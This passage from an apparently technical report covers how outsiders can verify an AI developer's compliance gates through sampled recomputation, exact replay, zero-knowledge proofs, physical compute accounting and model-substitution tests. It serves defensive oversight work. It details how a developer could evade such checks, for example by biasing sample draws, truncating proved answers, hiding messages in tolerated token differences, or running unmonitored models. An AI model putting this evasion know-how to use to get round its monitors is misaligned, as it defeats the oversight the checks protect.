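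Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and this has a similar shortcut. Suppose the developer's machine claims that the weight table W times the input x gives y. The verifier has chosen a secret list of random numbers s beforehand and calculated sW once. It then checks whether

s · y = (sW) · x

This check takes two short multiplications instead of one with the whole table, and a developer who doesn't know s has almost no chance of passing it with a wrong y. *Maverick* (2026) uses checks on matrix products to let a client verify a remote model while it generates text. For a version of Llama 4 with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no work beyond running the model. This is difficult to use in a compliance gate because someone has to calculate sW from the real weights without letting the developer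 learn s.

A verifier can also have a random sample of the work rerun, or require a mathematical proof that the work was correct. Both methods leave only a small checker in the trusted computing base.

### Commit before the challenge

Suppose the safety classifier in condition (b) screens ten million requests a day. A verifier can check a sample of them in five steps:

1. The developer writes a record of each request, with the response, the classifier's score and the hashes of both models. It puts the records in a Merkle tree and sends the root hash to the verifier every hour.
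2. The verifier draws record numbers at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer delivers those records and the classifier's weights to a sealed environment, a guarded set of computers that can send out only a short verdict.
4. The computers there run the classifier again on the recorded text.
5. A small program checks that the records belong to the root hash, compares the old scores with the new ones, and reports whether they match.

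The first two steps must happen in that order. If the challenge came first, the developer could leave the classifier off all day and run it only on the 1,000 requests the verifier asked about. Once the verifier has the root hash, the developer can't change a record without being found out.

The developer must not be able to influence the draw either. Deriving the record numbers from the root hash would save a message, but the developer could then change an irrelevant byte in one record, get a new root hash, and see whether the new selection avoids the bad records. If 1 per cent of the records are bad and the selection contains 300, about one attempt in 20 will succeed.

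A record that the developer can't produce has to count as a failed check, because the developer could otherwise discard records that show violations. The developer must therefore keep its customers' requests until the verifier has chosen which records to check, which may conflict with a promise to delete them. The developer must also add a random number to each record before hashing it. Without one, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

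The sealed environment is the part that takes the most work to build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme for verifying rules about AI in data centres. It needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in those data centres and a "mutually verified data center" for computations that protect each side's secrets. They judge that states can't verify such rules today but could after about five years of serious effort.

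Recomputation happens after the customer has received the response, so it can show that a runtime gate has been failing but can't block a dangerous answer. With a release gate, the verifier can finish the check before the model goes into service.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the records is bad, a random check passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95 per cent confidence, the verifier finds the share that would still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time:

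(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is roughly 3/n.

| Checks, all passed | Bad share is at most (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a bad share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. As long as it is much larger than the sample, 1,000 checks reveal as much about ten billion requests as about ten million.

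The 95 per cent describes the method, not the probability that the developer has complied. A noncompliant developer can pass one day's checks by luck, but is unlikely to keep doing so. One that mishandles 0.1 per cent of requests has a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000 checks on one day, and less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing them every day for a week.

The bound assumes that the records are chosen truly at random and that the check recognises every bad one. If it recognises only half of them, 1,000 clean checks show that the bad share is at most 0.60 per cent instead of 0.30. The check can't recognise some kinds of failure at all. If the classifier misses dangerous requests written in a cipher, rerunning it will reproduce the miss, however many records the verifier checks.

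A violation can also be serious even if it affects very few records. Suppose the developer turns off the classifier for one favoured customer, who sends 100 of the day's ten million requests and receives working instructions for making a pathogen. A verifier that checks 10,000 random records has a 9.5 per cent chance of drawing any of the 100. If it draws none, it will correctly conclude that at most 0.03 per cent of the records are bad, since the real figure is 0.001 per cent. If there were only one such response, the chance of finding it would be 0.1 per cent. The verifier could run a filter that needs little computation over all the records inside the sealed environment and check more of the suspicious ones, but this helps only with violations the filter can detect. Random sampling works best against cheating that has to be frequent to be worthwhile, such as using a cheaper classifier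 to save money.

For a release gate, the verifier shouldn't rely on a small sample. In the earlier example of a model that gave 62 dangerous answers out of 1,000, the developer needs to falsify only 13 answers to get below the 5 per cent limit. Checking 100 of the 1,000 would catch at least one falsified answer about 75 per cent of the time. Recomputing all 1,000 is practical and removes the risk that the sample misses them.

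### Why the same input gives different numbers

Comparing results is simple only if an honest rerun gives the same result, and on AI hardware it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

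The cause is rounding. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each addition rounds back down, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A GPU divides long sums among many small units, and the order of addition depends on the software and on how many requests the GPU is processing in a batch. The differences are tiny, but if two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

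*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured such differences in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Changing the batch size altered the numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic. With an 8-bit method that sets its scale from the whole batch, the change was up to 0.03. A change of that size in a classifier's score could turn 0.49 into 0.52 and reverse the verdict.

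Little of this is truly random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran many open models on two widely used, unmodified inference engines and got identical bits every time the conditions were the same. The only exceptions came from certain routines for compressed weights, in which the GPU's units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For everything else, exact replay is possible if the developer records:

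- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that it serves
- how it divided the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

To reproduce the choice of tokens, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the random seed. Only the batch size changes between steps, and recording it takes one integer per step. Engines that process some prompts while generating other responses in the same batch must also log the lengths. The contents of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so a verifier can replay one customer's request without seeing anyone else's.

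The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU. In a test on one attention block of a small Qwen model with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the leading systems. It doesn't cover training either, which more often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can replace these with deterministic ones.

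Cankaya estimates how many CPUs it would take to check 3,200 sequences a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server CPUs, and imitating the rounding would multiply that by at least ten. Thirty or so CPUs would be a trivial expense for a regulator, and if 0.1 per cent of sequences were bad, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya calculated the number of CPUs from their rated speed, so the real number could be quite different.

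Making the developer's system deterministic doesn't help a verifier that uses different software. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) examines pairs of implementations that each produce the same output every time, but whose outputs differ from each other. A developer can at least remove the effect of batch size by using routines that always add in the same order. Cankaya cites a 20 per cent loss of speed for one set of these routines and a claim of minimal overhead for DeepSeek's newer ones. *LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate tokens in the usual fast way, replay them in batches of a fixed shape, and send them to the user only if the replay matches. If it doesn't, the server goes back and corrects them.

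### What tolerance costs

Without exact replay, the verifier has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much room this leaves for cheating. In their main method, Token-DiFR, the developer and the verifier share the random seed used for choosing tokens. The verifier feeds the developer's response into its own copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Feeding in the response keeps one early difference from throwing off the rest of the comparison. It also saves time, because a model can often read text three to five times faster than it can write it.

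Over 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. When the developer had secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits, the method distinguished the resulting output from that of the original weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method worked less well when the verifier had to accept several types of GPU as honest. For one mixture-of-experts model, the basic version couldn't reliably detect a fault that, 1 per cent of the time, made the model choose at random between its two most likely tokens. The problem was solved either by using the developer's hardware and software or by giving more weight to rare large differences.

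Another method compares fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which the developer saves while the model runs. *TOPLOC* needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a method by Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But they point out that a fingerprint shows only that the text and the internal activity belong together. Under condition (a), the developer could write harmless answers by hand, run the real model over them and submit fingerprints that match. Token-DiFR would expose this, because the model wouldn't choose those words with the agreed seed. The verifier should supply the seed so that the developer can't pick a favourable one.

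Tolerance also lets the developer hide messages in the output. If 2 per cent of tokens may differ, a 1,000-token response has about 20 places where the developer could choose between two acceptable tokens, enough to carry 20 bits of secret data. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit these messages but can't eliminate them.

### Hiding the claimed answer from the accelerator

To recompute a large model at a reasonable speed, the verifier needs an AI accelerator, but it may have no more reason to trust that accelerator than the developer's. The instructor-executor design keeps the accelerator out of the trusted computing base. The instructor is a minimal checker that holds the developer's record. It sends the inputs to the executor, an ordinary accelerator, but withholds the claimed result, which a dishonest executor could otherwise return without doing the computation. The executor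 returns its own result, and the instructor compares it with the claimed one.

This fails if the result is easy to guess. Anthropic's classifiers refuse about 0.05 per cent of traffic, so an executor that always answered "safe" would be right 99.95 per cent of the time. The instructor should therefore compare something long and unpredictable, such as a hash of the model's internal state at the last layer and last token. That state depends on almost all the arithmetic before it. Hashes require exact replay, because two nearly equal states have completely different hashes. If the verifier feeds in the developer's response to save time, as in Token-DiFR, the executor already has the claimed tokens, so only the internal state can be withheld from it.

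The executor could still share a flaw with the developer's machine, such as a back door in both chips that might change a score in the same way. When a company and a regulator, or two governments, distrust each other's suppliers, each can bring its own instructor and executor into the sealed environment. A verdict leaves only if both systems agree, so a forged pass requires both to fail in the same way.

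The developer will worry that the verifier's machine could leak the weights. The developer can ask for a copy of everything that leaves the environment and check that it contains only the verdict. A machine built to report false disagreements could still leak a little information, because each resulting stop would give its owner one bit. The parties should agree in advance how many disagreements they will accept before somebody investigates.

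### How a proof replaces the repetition

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to repeat the computation or see the developer's weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce a given response from a given prompt.

The prover first writes the computation as an enormous set of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. It then combines the equations into one polynomial that is zero everywhere if every equation holds, but at only a tiny fraction of its points if any equation is false. The verifier picks a random point and requires the prover to show that the polynomial is zero there. This check will almost certainly expose one wrong multiplication among billions, which checking a random sample of the multiplications would almost certainly miss.

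Here too, the prover must commit before it learns the random point. Most systems calculate the point from a hash of the commitment. This is safe here, unlike when choosing 300 records, because the chance of a lucky point is too small for retrying to help. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that chance at about 1 in 2¹⁰³ for its system.

People often judge these proofs by the speed of zkLLM, a system from 2024. Karvonen and colleagues report that it took 803 seconds to prove one run of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. That figure is now out of date:

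| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4, 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token text | No |

FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and its time in the table comes from *Maverick*. It runs faster in batches, at about 111 tokens per second according to Solberg. By Solberg's calculation, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token. Proving a text still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on it. One proof costs about 6.4 cents, is 135 megabytes in size, and takes 19 seconds to check on a single CPU core.

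At these prices, a developer could prove a sample of requests but not all of them. If the classifier in condition (b) were as large as this Qwen model and each request had 4,096 tokens, proving all ten million daily requests would cost $640,000 a day and keep about 10,700 GPUs busy. Proving 3,000 random requests would cost $192 a day and need four GPUs. But the sampling bound would apply again, so the favoured customer with 100 unscreened requests would probably go undetected.

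Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all of them. At 3,000 proofs a day, a developer would reveal all of a secret model's weights within a week. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

Both systems replace the model's rounded decimals with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions lost up to 1.6 points on a general knowledge test and 1.7 on a mathematics test. As with a compressed model, the developer then has to serve the version it proved. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove responses from ordinary, unmodified serving software. But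 one of its main results is 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of its zero-knowledge argument is unfinished. Other researchers need to examine the work before a regulator relies on it.

Published speeds are hard to compare because the test set-ups differ. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports measured times of 104 to 526 seconds on CPUs for three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with texts of only 16 tokens. Solberg gives about 22 seconds for GPT-2 with the prover that Qu, Sun and colleagues describe in *zkGPT*. *NanoZK* (2026) gives GPU times for larger models, but states that these are projections from CPU tests on smaller ones.

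Committing to all the intermediate values and revealing a random path through them takes much less computation than proving every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a run of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But the method's security depends on an assumption, supported by experiments, that a substituted model produces visibly different values. The method also reveals the values and weights along the path.

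### Proofs of test results and of training

A test result comes from a longer computation of the same kind. The developer proves each answer, then proves that the grader gave the reported marks and that they add up to the reported score. At Sable's price, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost $64, and proving the grading would cost perhaps as much again if the grading model is the same size. This cost is negligible for a release gate, so there is no need to prove only a sample of the answers.

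Proofs make it harder to keep test questions secret. A TEE or a sealed environment can hide the questions from the developer, but a prover has to know the prompt. The auditor can wait to reveal the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, so that the developer can't train the model to fail them. The auditor then needs new questions for the next model.

Proofs of training are less advanced. If a proof covered every step from the random starting weights to the finished model, it could show that no data outside a committed set had influenced the result, which no test of the finished model can do. In earlier systems, proving time grows with the number of steps. At one minute per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take 69 days to prove on one machine. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by certifying the outcome of training instead. It takes 206 seconds to commit to the weights and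 41 to 59 seconds to produce a certificate, which an auditor can check in under half a second. But the certificate doesn't establish what happened at each step, so it is weaker evidence of compliance with a rule that bans certain training data.

### What a proof leaves in the base

The developer's proving software doesn't have to be trusted, because the check should reject a wrong proof even if bugs or back doors in that software produced it. The verifier's program and the equations behind it are still in the trusted computing base, and mistakes there are subtle. Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so large numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, a score of 120 equals a score of 19. If the equations don't limit the size of the numbers, a developer can prove a false score.

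Solberg's tests include a forgery of this type that changes every token a small model writes. The verifier rejects it, but would accept it if one of the equations were slightly looser. Anthropic used a computer to check the mathematical proof of FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the programs that implement the protocol.

The verifier also has to check exactly what the proved statement covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated response as a valid shorter one. Under condition (a), a developer could therefore cut off every dangerous answer just before the useful part and get a low score with valid proofs. Sable's statement includes the rule for when a response ends. It also covers the full text the model received, including any hidden instructions, and derives the random seed partly from a number the client chooses. The verifier must still get the commitment to the weights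 and the hash of the model's other constants from a source other than the developer's server.

Outsiders also need to check that the weights in service come from the committed weights, because developers often sign the full weights and serve a compressed version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that outsiders repeat the compression and compare hashes, as they would with a reproducible build. This works only if honest compression always produces the same file. For llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models, one compiler setting made the files identical on the platforms tested, but it wasn't the default in September 2026. Outsiders couldn't recreate one input to the compression, a file recording which weights matter most, on the tested CPUs, so the developer has to put its hash on record. If the developer uses other weights for a customer's response and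 never proves that response, the proofs for other responses provide no information about it.

### Attestation, recomputation and proofs compared

| Method | Cost | What stays in the trusted computing base | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Often a few per cent with tuned software on recent GPUs | Chip maker, its keys and firmware, the attested software, physical protection | Weights and prompts stay in the TEE unless someone breaks it |
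| Recomputing a sample | A tiny share of the original computing, plus the sealed environment and stored records | The random draw, the instructors, the seals, and executors without a shared flaw | Sampled records and weights enter the sealed environment; only a verdict should leave |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Tens of times the original computing or more, for each response proved | The proof system, the verifier's program, the statement and the commitments | Weights stay with the developer; the verifier usually sees the prompt and response |

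For condition (a), cost hardly matters, so the choice depends on whether the developer's weights or the auditor's questions need more protection. A proof suits a developer that won't let its weights leave its premises, and a sealed environment suits an auditor that wants to reuse its questions.

For condition (b), only attestation has low enough overhead to cover every response as it happens. Recomputing a random sample partly offsets attestation's weakness against physical attacks, because it can expose a wrong score even in a report with a valid signature. To cheat on a large scale, the developer would then have to both break the chip and corrupt the recomputation. Two rival states that reject each other's chips can omit attestation, but they then have no evidence about responses that nobody recomputed or proved.

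## Detecting models and workloads the gate never checked

Attestation, recomputation and proofs check only what the developer submits, whether a machine, a record or a response, so a developer can avoid the gate by leaving work out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the easiest way. Next to the attested confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor starts a second one that runs a different model without monitoring. The attested machine can't detect the second one because the hardware isolates them from each other.

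### Why the gate's own records can't settle it

A developer could run only the gate in one data centre, and in another run the gate in exactly the same way but also run an unscreened model on other machines. The attestation reports, log entries, hashes and proofs from the two gates would be identical, so any test a verifier applied to them would give the same answer for both data centres. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because none of the records would be false.

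The difference has to appear somewhere outside the gate. The second data centre has more chips at work, so it uses more electricity, fills more memory and probably sends more traffic. A verifier can treat this as a problem of accounting:

capacity of all chips = declared work + idle time + undeclared work

To bound the last term, the verifier has to know the other three, and the developer can falsify each of them. It can own uncounted chips, claim that busy chips were idle, or declare that a job needed 100 GPUs when it needed 60. Rerunning a sample of the declared jobs exposes overstated computing needs, but detecting uncounted chips and false idle claims requires physical evidence.

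### How small a gap matters

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner diverts 1 per cent of them:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second
10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Training rarely keeps GPUs at their full rate. At 40 per cent of that rate, which is fairly typical for a large run, training would take 289 days.

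The target of 10²⁴ operations comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft bans training runs above this Strict Threshold and allows runs between 10²², the Monitored Threshold, and 10²⁴ under supervision. For comparison, it puts DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and many are freely available, so the draft also bans modifying such models with more than 10²³ operations of further training.

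| Limit | Operations | 100 GPUs at full rate | 100 GPUs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, supervised training | 10²² | 28 hours | 2.9 days |
| Draft treaty, ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | 12 days | 29 days |
| Draft treaty, ban on training | 10²⁴ | 116 days | 289 days |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |

A gap of 1 per cent hardly matters for the European threshold, but it would let a treaty member break the ban on further training within a month. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations in a year, the accounts would have to be accurate to within about 80 GPUs, which is 0.8 per cent of this data centre and 0.08 per cent of one ten times the size. An owner can also spread a run over several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will reduce efficiency only slightly. Ten data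 centres of this size that each hid 1 per cent would then reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

Under condition (b), every response the runtime gate doesn't screen is a violation, so no threshold protects the verifier. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. Even at a tenth of their full rate, the 100 hidden GPUs could generate over four million 1,000-token responses a day.

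### Physical evidence from outside the gate

The table lists the main sources of evidence. The first five ratings are from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The last two follow Gloria Z, who considers completeness a problem with no settled design.

| Evidence | What it measures | What the verifier has to trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips exist and who has them | Makers' records, and identifiers that nobody can copy | Near-term; trade data usable now |
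| Location checks | How far a chip is from known servers | That the chip's key is still inside it | Near-term, using software |
| Power meters | Total electricity use | The meters, and the absence of another supply | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like training | The sensors, and that nobody disguises the job | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| On-chip metering | Operations performed by each chip | The chip maker, the counter and its firmware | Needs research and development |
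| Network taps | All data entering or leaving a group of machines | The taps, the perimeter and a sealed environment | No settled design |
| Timed memory challenges | Whether certain data is in a machine's memory | The clock, the distance and the stated memory size | No settled design |

A registry of chips can start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen made advanced chips in 2023. It won't include chips that disappeared before it began, and it doesn't record what a chip is doing. Location checks help keep it up to date. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has copied its key to another machine. The estimated cost of a worldwide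 system is under $1 million over several years.

Power meters are better at finding an undeclared data centre than a hidden job in a declared one. The training run for BLOOM, a large open model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. If each GPU draws about a kilowatt with its share of the servers and cooling, a data centre with 10,000 of them draws 10 megawatts, and a run like BLOOM's would add 1.5 per cent. Changes in customer demand could easily hide that increase. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that measures how often power monitoring raises a false alarm.

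Workload classifiers, which combine power readings with network traffic and chip activity, have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both training and other work, and ten of 10,000 jobs are secret training runs, it will flag nine or ten of those runs along with about 500 innocent jobs, and somebody has to investigate them all. The 95 per cent figure also comes from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an owner that disguises its work, for example by mixing training with ordinary serving, and their accuracy falls when an owner spreads training over several providers. Workload classifiers do not help check condition (b), because a chatbot with a safety classifier looks much the same from outside as one without.

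Cloud companies' billing records are another source that regulators can use today, but a developer with its own data centre writes its own records.

On-chip metering would measure the quantity that the treaty limits. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware interface can access them, so they suit a regulator whose companies cooperate. A meter that resists tampering by the chip's owner would need dedicated governance hardware, which is years away.

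### Network taps and timed memory challenges

A network tap needs no change to the AI chip. An optical splitter on each cable into and out of a group of machines copies the light to a small device, which hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The developer stores the traffic or keeps what it needs to reproduce it. A random sample is then checked against the declared jobs by recomputation in a sealed environment. A hidden job can still run inside the group, but its results have to leave as traffic that doesn't match any declared job.

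How much a developer can smuggle past the taps depends on how exact the check is. A tolerant check allows about 20 hidden bits in a 1,000-token response, so ten million responses a day can carry 25 megabytes of hidden data. At that rate, the weights of a secretly trained model with 100 billion weights, about 200 gigabytes, would take 22 years to move out. A secret answer of 1,000 tokens is only about 16,000 bits, which fits into 800 responses. Taps with a tolerant check can therefore keep a hidden model's weights from leaving, but the verifier needs exact replay to stop hidden answers.

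The perimeter also has to be physical, because data could bypass the taps through an extra cable, a radio link or a fingernail-sized memory card, which can hold 200 gigabytes. For a model that only serves customers, the perimeter can enclose a few hundred chips. A large training run exchanges data among thousands of chips, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or handle the much faster links inside it.

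Timed memory challenges check what a GPU is holding in memory. Gloria Z describes a test in which a GPU must quickly compute something with the declared weights, which it can't do in time unless they are already in its fast memory. The same idea can show that there is no room for a second model. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and the declared model occupies 60. The verifier fills the other 20 with random numbers, then asks for a hash of randomly chosen stretches, with a deadline too short to fetch the numbers from elsewhere. An owner who has overwritten them with another model will fail.

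This test works only if the verifier's device is close to the machine and can distinguish the GPU's own memory from that of a neighbour on a fast connection. The machine also has to stop serving during the test, because it normally uses the spare memory for customers' conversations. A pass applies only to the moment of the test, and the owner could load another model soon afterwards, so the challenges have to be frequent and unannounced.

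Gloria Z argues for using several of these methods together because a cheating owner would have to keep one false account consistent with all of them. A job disguised in the power readings would still need memory and network traffic. Even so, Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for verifying data centre rules depends on new verification hardware, and much of what remains unsettled is how to design it. Methods used inside a data centre don't help with one that the verifier doesn't know about. Finding those takes registries, satellite images and intelligence work.

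### When the provider serves a different model

A smaller version of the problem arises when a developer passes the test with one model and serves another. The verifier then knows where the service is and can query it like any customer, without the developer's permission. Attestation can tie a response to an audited model, but only if the developer takes part.

Most of the research concerns resellers that charge for an expensive model and deliver a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent and the resold versions about 37 per cent.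 Zhang and colleagues chose the three services partly for their popularity and don't generalise to the rest. They also warn that a match with another model's fingerprint is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a service that passes once may change models later.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the methods then available against a provider that tries to avoid detection. The results were discouraging:

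- Classifiers trained on 10,000 texts from each version couldn't distinguish four models from their compressed versions. Their accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, which is guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98 per cent for entirely different models.
- A statistical comparison of outputs seldom detected compression in small models. It did better on large ones, but when the provider sent only 20 per cent of requests to the compressed version, the test did no better than chance.
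- Benchmark scores barely moved. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version 77.8. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.
- Asking a model what it is doesn't help, since a hidden instruction can make it claim to be another.

The probabilities a model assigns to each token were the strongest evidence. But many providers don't disclose them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison.

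Later methods do considerably better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each ordinary-looking prompt once to the service and many times to the auditor's own copy of the model. The test scores every answer by how predictable its words are to that copy, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so an uneven spread over many prompts reveals a substitute. With the same number of queries, the test beat two others at detecting compression, fine-tuning, hidden jailbreak instructions and complete replacement of the model. It requires the model's weights, and if the developer keeps those secret, a regulator could have them only in a sealed environment.

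*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects model substitution using only the ability to ask the model questions. It asks about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, where the model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong. The models examined repeated their own answers 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time. In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would save a provider money or trouble. It raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials, though so few trials cannot rule out a false alarm rate of up to 17 per cent. In simulations, it detected substitution 95 per cent of the time when only 15 per cent of requests went to the substitute. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

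*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an even simpler method, which asks a model to choose at random from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and these options differ from one model to the next. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 earlier answers to each question from a trusted source. For the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely, the audit was right over 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

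### Adapting these tests to a developer-run gate

A reseller gains by serving a weaker model than it advertises, but under condition (a) the danger is that the developer gets a weak model approved and then serves a stronger one that would have failed. Fang and colleagues excluded substitutes from a more expensive class from the 155, so their perfect score doesn't cover this case. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of their 16 models, which include upgrades.

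These tests also need a trusted source for comparison, usually the developer's official service. When the developer runs the gate, that service is what is being checked, so the auditor could instead collect the reference answers from the model during its release test. The method of Miao and colleagues needs 5,000 short questions, which cost less than a dollar for the models they priced.

Miao and colleagues found that the method often flags an honest service that has changed only its settings. When they asked DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase letters, for instance, the audit almost always rejected it. Such a rejection is unfair to a reseller, but it may be useful for a compliance gate. If an approval covers the prompt template and the settings, it lapses when they change, so the alarm would be justified. The test can't show whether the cause was a new model, a new instruction or an added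 search tool, so somebody has to investigate.

A harder problem is that the developer can recognise the audit. The same odd question asked fifty times is easy to notice, a problem Miao and colleagues leave for future work. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions that resemble ordinary ones, but claim no security against a provider that recognises them perfectly. Even undetectable questions would test only the model served to the auditor's own account. Auditors can buy access through many ordinary accounts, which makes large-scale substitution risky for the developer, but this, like random sampling, will probably miss a substitution made for a single favoured customer.

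### What the developer has to reveal

This evidence exposes information that developers and states would rather keep private. A chip registry reveals how much computing power a company has, and traffic and power readings indicate how heavily the company uses it. Gloria Z notes that researchers have used performance counters to extract secrets from protected virtual machines. The draft treaty also gives the treaty body's staff restricted access to the training data of supervised runs. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

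The usual reply to the fear of losing trade secrets is that commitments disclose content only when the verifier challenges them. If the verifier checks 1,000 of ten million daily requests, 9,999 in every 10,000 never leave the developer's storage, and the rest go only to the sealed environment. This is a good answer, and this arrangement is also much better for customers than having an inspector read their conversations.

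It is less convincing in two respects. The number and timing of the hashes still show how much traffic there was, which might reveal a company's sales or a military operation, so the taps should send hashes on a fixed schedule and add dummy ones. The developer also has to keep the traffic for possible challenges, and hackers could steal it or courts could order its release. Hashing raw traffic makes this worse, because each hash may cover several people's messages, and a challenge to one message exposes the others.

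Governments will probably ask to exempt their most secret machines. If a treaty bans runs of 10²⁴ operations, 80 exempt GPUs are enough to complete a forbidden run within a year. The verifier would at least have to count the exempt machines and make sure no others are added.

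## Who runs the gate and who can overrule it

People set a compliance gate's threshold, choose the version of the test, sign the result, decide which machines to exempt, grant other exceptions and amend the rule. They belong in the trusted computing base as much as the scoring script does. If a manager raises the limit in condition (a) from 5 to 10 per cent the day before the test, a model that gives dangerous answers 6.2 per cent of the time will now pass, and every hash, signature and proof behind the verdict will still be correct. The verifier can use attestation to confirm that the software used 10 per cent, but also needs to know who had the right to choose that figure.

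### A developer that rewrote its own gate

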